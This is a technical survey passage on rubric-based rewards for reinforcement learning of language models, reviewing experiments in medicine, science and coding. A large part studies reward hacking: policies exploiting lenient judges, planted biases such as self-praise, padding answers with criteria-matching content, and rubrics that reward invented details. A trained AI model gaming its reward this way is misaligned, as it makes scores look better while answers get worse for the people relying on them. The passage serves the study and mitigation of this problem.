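However, the wording of a pitfall has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues' published instructions for medical rubrics tell the model to begin many pitfalls with "Does not mention", which describes the mistake. A program that added the weight whenever a judge agreed with such a sentence would reward the omission.

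### One verdict or many

Gunjal and colleagues call this method *explicit aggregation*, because a program adds up separate verdicts. They also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The program then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

With implicit aggregation, the designer doesn't have to decide whether a criterion deserves a weight of 3 or 5. The judge can also treat an invented charge as fatal when the whole recommendation rests on it and as minor when it concerns two dollars of postage. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, so the rubric loses some of its transparency advantage over a reward model.

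Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with the implicit version. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding from evaluation: when completeness is very important, a judge that applies a detailed rubric to the whole answer does better than one that checks items in isolation, because the item-by-item judge is more likely to miss what the answer as a whole lacks. Simpler, separate verdicts therefore aren't necessarily more accurate.

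### What rubrics added in training

For the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. One set of runs used about 20,000 medical questions, and another used about 20,000 science questions. Each run lasted 300 steps with 16 rollouts per question, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the simplest comparison, the same judge rated each answer from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) without a rubric.

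The medical models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the science model's gain was 7%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for individual questions.

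The plain rating is an easy baseline, because that judge sees neither a rubric nor a reference answer. A smaller experiment shows how much each of these contributes. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
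| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points. Giving it a rubric that the model wrote without seeing the reference answer added 8.1, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer added 12.0. So a good reference answer accounts for much of the benefit, and a designer who already has one gains about 4 points by turning it into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference-based rating, but the gap in their table is only 0.3 points.

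The model-written rubrics did slightly better than the physicians', but the difference is too small to mean much, since an apparently identical set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. The other comparison also tested parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls didn't help because a model writing them can't foresee the mistakes another model will make. Confusion over "does not mention" could also have contributed. These results give little evidence that the four categories matter, though it probably helps to include more than the essential criteria.

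Rubrics may help weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%, so the benefit doesn't shrink smoothly as judges get larger.

### Criteria from the model's own answers

Reference answers are expensive, and many tasks have none. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them by pooling the policy's own attempts.

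The policy writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model reads all eight, without seeing the question, and combines them into one answer. It then turns the combined answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and each answer's reward is the fraction it meets. All criteria count equally. To discourage padding, Jayalath and colleagues also subtracted 1 from the reward of any health answer longer than 750 tokens.

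They tested three small models on 500 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. They also compared these rubrics with two other rewards: the physicians' rubrics and the judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer was equivalent to the pooled answer.

| Model | Before training | Rubric from pooled answer | Physicians' rubric | Equivalence to pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
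| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the gains over the starting models are clear. The pooled answer also matters, since the Llama model reached only 0.34 when it wrote its criteria from the question alone.

The equivalence test is strict. Two long pieces of health advice are rarely equivalent in every respect, so the judge may reject all eight answers in a group, and when all eight scores are equal, GRPO gets no training signal. After training with this reward, Llama scored lower than it did at the start. The comparison supports partial credit at least as much as it supports rubrics.

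With this method, the designer doesn't have to write a reference answer or criteria, but the original model determines what counts as good. If all eight invoice memos omit the duplicate delivery, the pooled memo will probably omit it too, and no criterion will mention it. Pooling can correct an error that every answer shares, but Jayalath and colleagues found that this happened on only about 1% of questions in mathematics, where they could check. Progress also stops once the policy's answers become so similar that there is little left to reconcile.

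The original model can also write bad criteria. In one published example, a doctor dictates notes on a stroke patient and asks for a formal admission report. The notes don't mention chest pain, recent falls or travel, but the model's criteria require the report to state that the patient has had none of these. They also require the report to list a statin, which isn't in the notes either. A report that invented these details would score higher than one that kept to the notes. GPT-4o, the judge, could apply the criteria perfectly and still reward the invention, because its instructions contain only the criterion and the answer.

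### Comparing answers under general principles

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba kept the comparisons of the older method but replaced the trained reward model with written principles, which they call a *meta-rubric*. It tells a judge how to write criteria, which ones to put first and which failures to treat as unacceptable, but contains no criteria for any particular task.

The software picks one rollout in the group at random as an anchor and compares the others with it. For each pair, the judge lists the important differences, turns them into weighted criteria, and gives a verdict on each criterion from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to +2 (much better). A program then takes the weighted average of the verdicts. Suppose one memo reports the duplicate delivery, but the anchor has a clearer layout. If the finding has a weight of 5 and a verdict of +2, and the layout has a weight of 2 and a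 verdict of −1, the memo scores (10 − 2) ÷ 7, or about 1.14. Checkable requirements, such as a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount.

The designer no longer has to write criteria for each task or decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Losing an absolute scale matters little under GRPO, which uses only the differences within a group. But the judge now chooses the criteria, their weights and the verdicts while looking at both answers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may form a preference first and then choose criteria that justify it.

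To reduce position bias, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge contradicted itself. The share of ties rose from about 30% to 45% during training. Answers from the same policy resemble each other, so many comparisons provide no signal.

Human preferences still set part of the standard. Jia and colleagues improved the meta-rubric by having a model edit it repeatedly and keeping the versions that best matched about 2,000 human choices. With the refined version, the judge chose the right answer 90.7% of the time on RewardBench v2, a test of graders, compared with 85.4% with the experts' first draft. The preferences shape a text that people can read and change, instead of the hidden parameters of a reward model.

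They then trained the same in-house model with different rewards and averaged the results of five tests. The average was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with answers scored one at a time under the same principles, and 71.3 with pairwise comparison. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, which rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The other four tests gained about one point on average, and one of them, EQ-Bench, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The method also takes a lot of computation. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring took 45% of the time for each training step.

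### Criteria from a code repository

A rubric's author may also know too little about the task. In a large program, a bug report alone doesn't show which files matter or what else depends on them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) therefore let an agent explore the code before writing the rubric.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could search and read the repository for up to 30 turns. It then wrote criteria under four headings: whether the changes are small and in the right place, whether they do what the report asks, whether they avoid cheating, such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, checked each proposed fix against the criteria without running the code, and a program combined the verdicts with the same weighted formula.

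Raghavendra and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 16 attempts at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but didn't train a policy on them. Hidden tests checked whether the chosen fix worked. For attempts by Qwen3-32B, a random choice succeeded 22.6% of the time and the rubric's choice 40.6%. The best rival method, a model that judged whether a fix looked correct, reached 37.1%. A perfect chooser would have reached 51.4%, because all 16 attempts failed on the other bugs. For a stronger coding model, the rubric reached 54.2% and the best rival 50.2%.

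When the same model wrote rubrics from the bug report alone, without exploring the repository, success fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for the stronger model. But exploring the repository also made the criteria more prescriptive. Without the repository, one criterion required a fix to target the code that handles relational operators. After exploring, the agent instead required a new method with a particular name in a particular class. A judge can check the second version more reliably, but a correct fix somewhere else would not meet it.

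The developers' fixes, which all pass the hidden tests, averaged 0.82 under Claude's rubrics and tended to lose marks for where they made their changes. Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the rubrics' objections to fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% as useful, such as those that identified a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, often because the criterion was too specific. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to study the code or write tests, but it depends on the agent to separate what a fix must achieve from how the agent would have written it.

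### When a rubric also scores the test

Unlike the coding experiment, the health experiments mostly lack an outcome that doesn't depend on a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and on HealthBench, and Jayalath and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. The final tests used physicians' criteria that the policy hadn't seen in training, but kept the same judge. If that judge gives credit for a vague mention of "seeking medical advice" when the criterion requires urgent care, training can teach the policy to be vague, and the test will score the vaguer answers as an improvement.

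Gunjal and colleagues' plain-rating baseline learned from the same judge as the rubric-trained policy, so a shared judge can't easily explain the whole difference between the training methods. But only the rubric-trained policy was trained with the kind of scoring later used to test it. A policy that learns to cover many separate points will do well on any test that counts points, whether or not a patient would find the answer clearer.

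The scores Jayalath and colleagues report depend heavily on the judge. Their Llama policy scored 0.38 when GPT-4o judged both training and test. In a separate experiment, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the test, the policy scored 0.48 after training with a small Llama judge and 0.54 after training with a 70-billion-parameter one. Training with the small judge is unlikely to work better than training with GPT-4o, so the Llama test judge was probably more lenient. Jayalath and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 to the stronger training judge, but it could also have come from training with a judge that closely resembled the test judge. Chen and colleagues report that judges favor answers from their own model family even when the criteria are objective, in some cases accepting wrong answers up to 50% of the time.

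Tests without a rubric avoid this problem but often measure something else. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond shows that rubric training can help a model answer multiple-choice science questions, but not that it helps the model write good advice. IFEval, one of the tests Jia and colleagues used, relies on a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. Pairwise rubrics beat the reward model by only 0.7 points on that test. Physicians could test the health models more directly by comparing the models' answers without knowing which reward had produced them. *Reference judges*, stronger graders that play no part in training, are a cheaper substitute, though they may miss the same flaws as the training judge.

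## How rubric rewards are gamed, and what reduces it

### A score that rises, then falls

Before rubrics became common, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect grader, in this case a reward model learned from comparisons. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human rater. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. A policy then trained against one of the smaller models, while the gold model scored its answers separately.

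The smaller model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and this formula fitted it well:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first term is the benefit of training, and β determines how quickly the grader's flaws cancel it. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β. With α at 1, for example, lowering β from 1/3 to 1/4 doubles the highest gold score the policy reaches, from about 2.5 to 5.0.

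A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. A designer can therefore improve the grader or stop training at the right moment, but finding that moment requires a measure of quality other than the training score. The gold model defined quality in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but no such model exists for a real memo.

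### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in rubric training. At Scale AI, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference judges.

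On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors mostly favored the policy. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts. They call a criterion *newly credited* if the training judge passes it now but didn't at the previous check. Then

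exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the invoice memo gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the criterion with weight 3 is the only one that all the reference judges reject, the exploitation rate is 30%. If even one judge accepts it, the rate is zero, so the measure leaves out every case where the judges disagree.

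| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

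The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't cheating more, because it also rises when real improvements become rarer and the number of false credits stays the same. But other measures show that the answers stopped improving. In the weak-judge medical run, the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. (Mahmoud and colleagues say this erased 25% of the gain, but their figures give about 19%.) With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

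The reference judges aren't ground truth either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each subject. On macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails, the reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The expert data gives little reason to trust the reference judges over the strong judge when they disagree, so some of the 15–28% exploitation in the strong judge's runs may be the reference judges' mistakes. The reference judges agree with one another on at least 95% of criteria, so they may well make the same mistakes.

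### How judges give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and used language models to sort them by the judge's error. Three kinds were about equally common. For the invoice memo, they might look like this:

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | Names both invoices for the duplicate delivery and states the amount at stake | The memo names the invoices but gives no amount |
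| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Explains why the case against the haulage firm is strong | The memo calls the case strong but gives no reason |
| Matches the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | States that the contract caps the fuel surcharge at 5% | The memo discusses fuel surcharges in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A designer could split compound criteria, or require the judge to quote the sentence that meets each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test either change.

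### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

In all these cases the judge misapplies a criterion. But a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important, as the theory of omitted attributes predicts. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the same judges made both comparisons, a better judge wouldn't solve this problem.

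Without rubrics, the judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The size of the drop was probably affected by the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the trained model, whose answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The drop also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

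Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers satisfied more of the criteria for what to include (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of those for what to avoid (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

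Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the "contain" criteria tended to be longer and to include more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the decline went away.

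### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the same reversal and tests it by experiment. After rubric training on medical prompts, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

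The paper attributes the gaming to the weighted sum, which gives as much reward for an easy reminder to drink water as for a difficult clinical decision of the same weight. The researchers checked this before training by editing the model's answers. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. When an answer had to meet several criteria together to earn any credit, the policy recovered about a third of the lost score. When the judge scored the whole list at once, the policy recovered nearly 40%. Cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. These experiments are better evidence of a cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, because each changes one thing. They may also help explain why Gunjal and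 colleagues got their best results from a single rating against the whole rubric.

The paper's own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group for the invoice memo has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time but the third, the strength of the company's case, only 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, meeting the third criterion one percentage point more often raises the expected reward by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81% of the group's weight, while the same improvement on an easy criterion raises it by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09%. In an equally weighted sum of the criteria, both improvements would raise the expected reward by the same amount.

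ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but that is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Designers also have to write grouped criteria more carefully, because one over-specific criterion can void a whole group, and a group that no rollout completes gives the policy no signal. Not every subject needs grouping. In writing, and less clearly in dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained with the ordinary sum to the untrained one.

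### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely say which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test system called CHERRL that adds one known bias:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a set format, a blessing for the reader, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers used the ordinary judge's score to measure quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health conversations, for eight runs in total.

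The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, and its performance could drop sharply as a result. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the other two runs, the rewarded feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

To date the start of hacking, the researchers tracked the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick. They defined the start as the first step where each measure exceeded its threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. Hacking started between step 68, for blessings in health answers, and step 478, for self-praise in instruction following.

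Within each set of tasks, the policy learned a trick sooner if early answers that used it also tended to be good. There were only three runs per set, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them. If careful invoice memos tend to contain tables, a policy would soon learn to use tables with a judge that gives them higher scores.

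The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking starts. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the ordinary judge's scores, and it compares early answers with late ones. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run used a small model with only one planted bias, and the agent detects hacking but doesn't repair the reward.

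### Knowing when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the policy a rubric and have it write ten answers to the prompt. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

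Both averages are per token. If they are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its context.

In the weak-judge runs, the gap moved towards zero until about the middle of training, then leveled off or reversed. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the end, so it couldn't be used to tell when the reference judges' reward had peaked. Stopping on time made only a small difference, though. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's reward peaked.

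The gap also can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training. A designer who relied on it would have kept training and ended up with the medical model that the rubric-free judges rated below the original.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns its reward only some of the time. All rollouts in a group keep the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

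They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as a reference judge on separate tests. These are the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, highest score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
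| Science, highest score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A designer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

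Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. Dropping groups scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately.

Almost every setting was run only once, though. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped separately, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. Without dropout, the model averaged 23.2. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the largest model's gain of 6 to 7 points in science.

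### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout and early stopping leave a faulty rubric unchanged, whereas *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rubric's faults before training starts. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For the invoice memo, it might report the duplicate delivery correctly but invent a waiting-time charge, which the rubric doesn't forbid. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious, and another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

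The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. The repaired rubrics' accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer. Writing out the bad answer lets the system check that the defect exists and that the rubric misses it.

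They then trained three small models with the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Some differences were small, such as Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 42.4% against 42.2% for the best rival. Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track a reference score during training to see whether hacking declined. The advantage remained after adjustments for length and style, but this is only indirect evidence about hacking.

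The method also depends on its judge to recognize defects. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with no honest complete answer, shows how much such checks can matter. Each task comes with a list of claims that the evidence permits or rules out. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, even the best rubric-writing model's rubrics rewarded a dishonest answer in 36% of cases, while rubrics that followed the lists faithfully never rewarded one. But when the researchers changed only the final check, keeping one model's rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, the measured rate varied from 33.3% to 75.6%.

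### Whether more criteria help

Rubric Armor's rubrics improved with few added criteria. On one set of test questions, the average number per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

Long rubrics can make the problem worse. Mahmoud et al. and Yang, Guo et al. both took rubrics from RubricHub, a collection whose medical rubrics average about 30 criteria in the dropout experiments. One example rubric in *Rubric Dropout* is for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. A sentence or two would answer the question, and one of the 16 criteria rewards a brief, direct statement. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two technical names for the condition at least twice each. The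 reward is both incomplete and over-prescribed, because a long answer with the right headings earns far more credit than the short one a parent would probably prefer.

Criteria like these also make hacking harder to measure. A training judge that accepts "loose ligaments" in place of "ligament laxity" has made an error under the rubric, even though the reader loses nothing by the substitution. That error would raise the exploitation rate if the reference judges all enforced the exact phrase.

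Before adding a criterion, a designer could test it on several good memos written in different ways and reject it if it lowers any of their scores. A ban on invented charges would pass this test, but requiring a table of all twenty totals might not.

Criteria about faults are harder to apply, however. The judge can find a table at a glance, but to confirm that a memo invents nothing, it must check every charge against the invoices. Like penalties for detected cheating, these criteria work only when the judge can detect the fault. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, criteria that required the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6% of the weight, and the share of these criteria that answers satisfied rose only from 36.2% to 39.1%.

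## Experiments on rewarding intermediate steps

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

The theory of potential-based shaping shows which step bonuses are safe, but most designers write bonuses by intuition and adjust them until training works. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way.

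The participants were seventeen doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American universities. All had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each attempt lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must go to the water to drink. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

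Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The aim was only to keep the agent from being hungry, so the obvious reward is 1 when it isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added something to it.

One participant chose these numbers:

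| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

These rewards work when the food and water are in adjacent corners. But when the two are in opposite corners of this participant's grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. The agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. If it stays at the water, it collects 0.5 at nearly every step. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to stay at the water and remain hungry.

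Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to the intended behavior. With the food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

The participants' comments suggest why. Most (83%) set the rewards by asking how good it is to be in each state. But the agent maximizes its total reward over the whole attempt, so the designer also has to consider how long the agent can stay in a state and keep collecting reward. Only 30% mentioned anything like this. The bonus of 0.1 for every invoice opened contains the same mistake.

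The study's other main finding is that participants overfitted their rewards, meaning that they tuned them to one algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) did this. The researchers trained agents with every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the submitted one under any of the algorithms by a margin of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training attempts, or four steps per 200-step attempt. This criterion is easy to meet because the margin is small and there are many comparisons. If a participant tried four rewards, the submitted one was compared with three others under three algorithms, and losing any of those nine comparisons counted as overfitting. Some differences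 were large, though. One participant tried a reward that produced about 28 steps without hunger per attempt under one algorithm, then submitted one that produced 0.2.

A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well one algorithm performed with each, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, which means they were almost unrelated. A step reward that worked in someone else's training run may fail with a different method or different settings.

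These results come from one small game, and the 53% depends on its hardest layout. Some participants may never have seen that layout, because the layout changed at random between training runs. The percentage can't be used to estimate how often professional environment builders make mistakes. But the researchers could find the mistakes only because the game has a known aim and a best policy that a computer can calculate. A memo has neither, so a designer who made the same mistake there would see only a policy with a good score.

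### Graders for single steps

Researchers working with language models have mostly trained graders, usually called process reward models, to score each reasoning step instead of writing the rewards by hand. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish these step rewards from rewards for a complete answer and rewards for each token.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison in 2022, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained policies on school-level word problems and also used graders to choose among finished answers. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and it needed less labeling. The reasoning was different. Among solutions with the right final answer, 14.0% of those from the previous best system contained a reasoning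 error, and Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4%. To get sound steps, they needed either step labels or a learned grader that imitated them. (Wrong final answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%.)

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Choosing one solution from each set, a grader trained on the step labels picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. This result became a standard argument for step rewards, but Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to rank solutions, not to train a policy.

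The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that step graders are often better than outcome graders at choosing among answers or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and step graders can lead to severe reward hacking. This may be because the step graders had too few step labels to learn from and give noisier scores.

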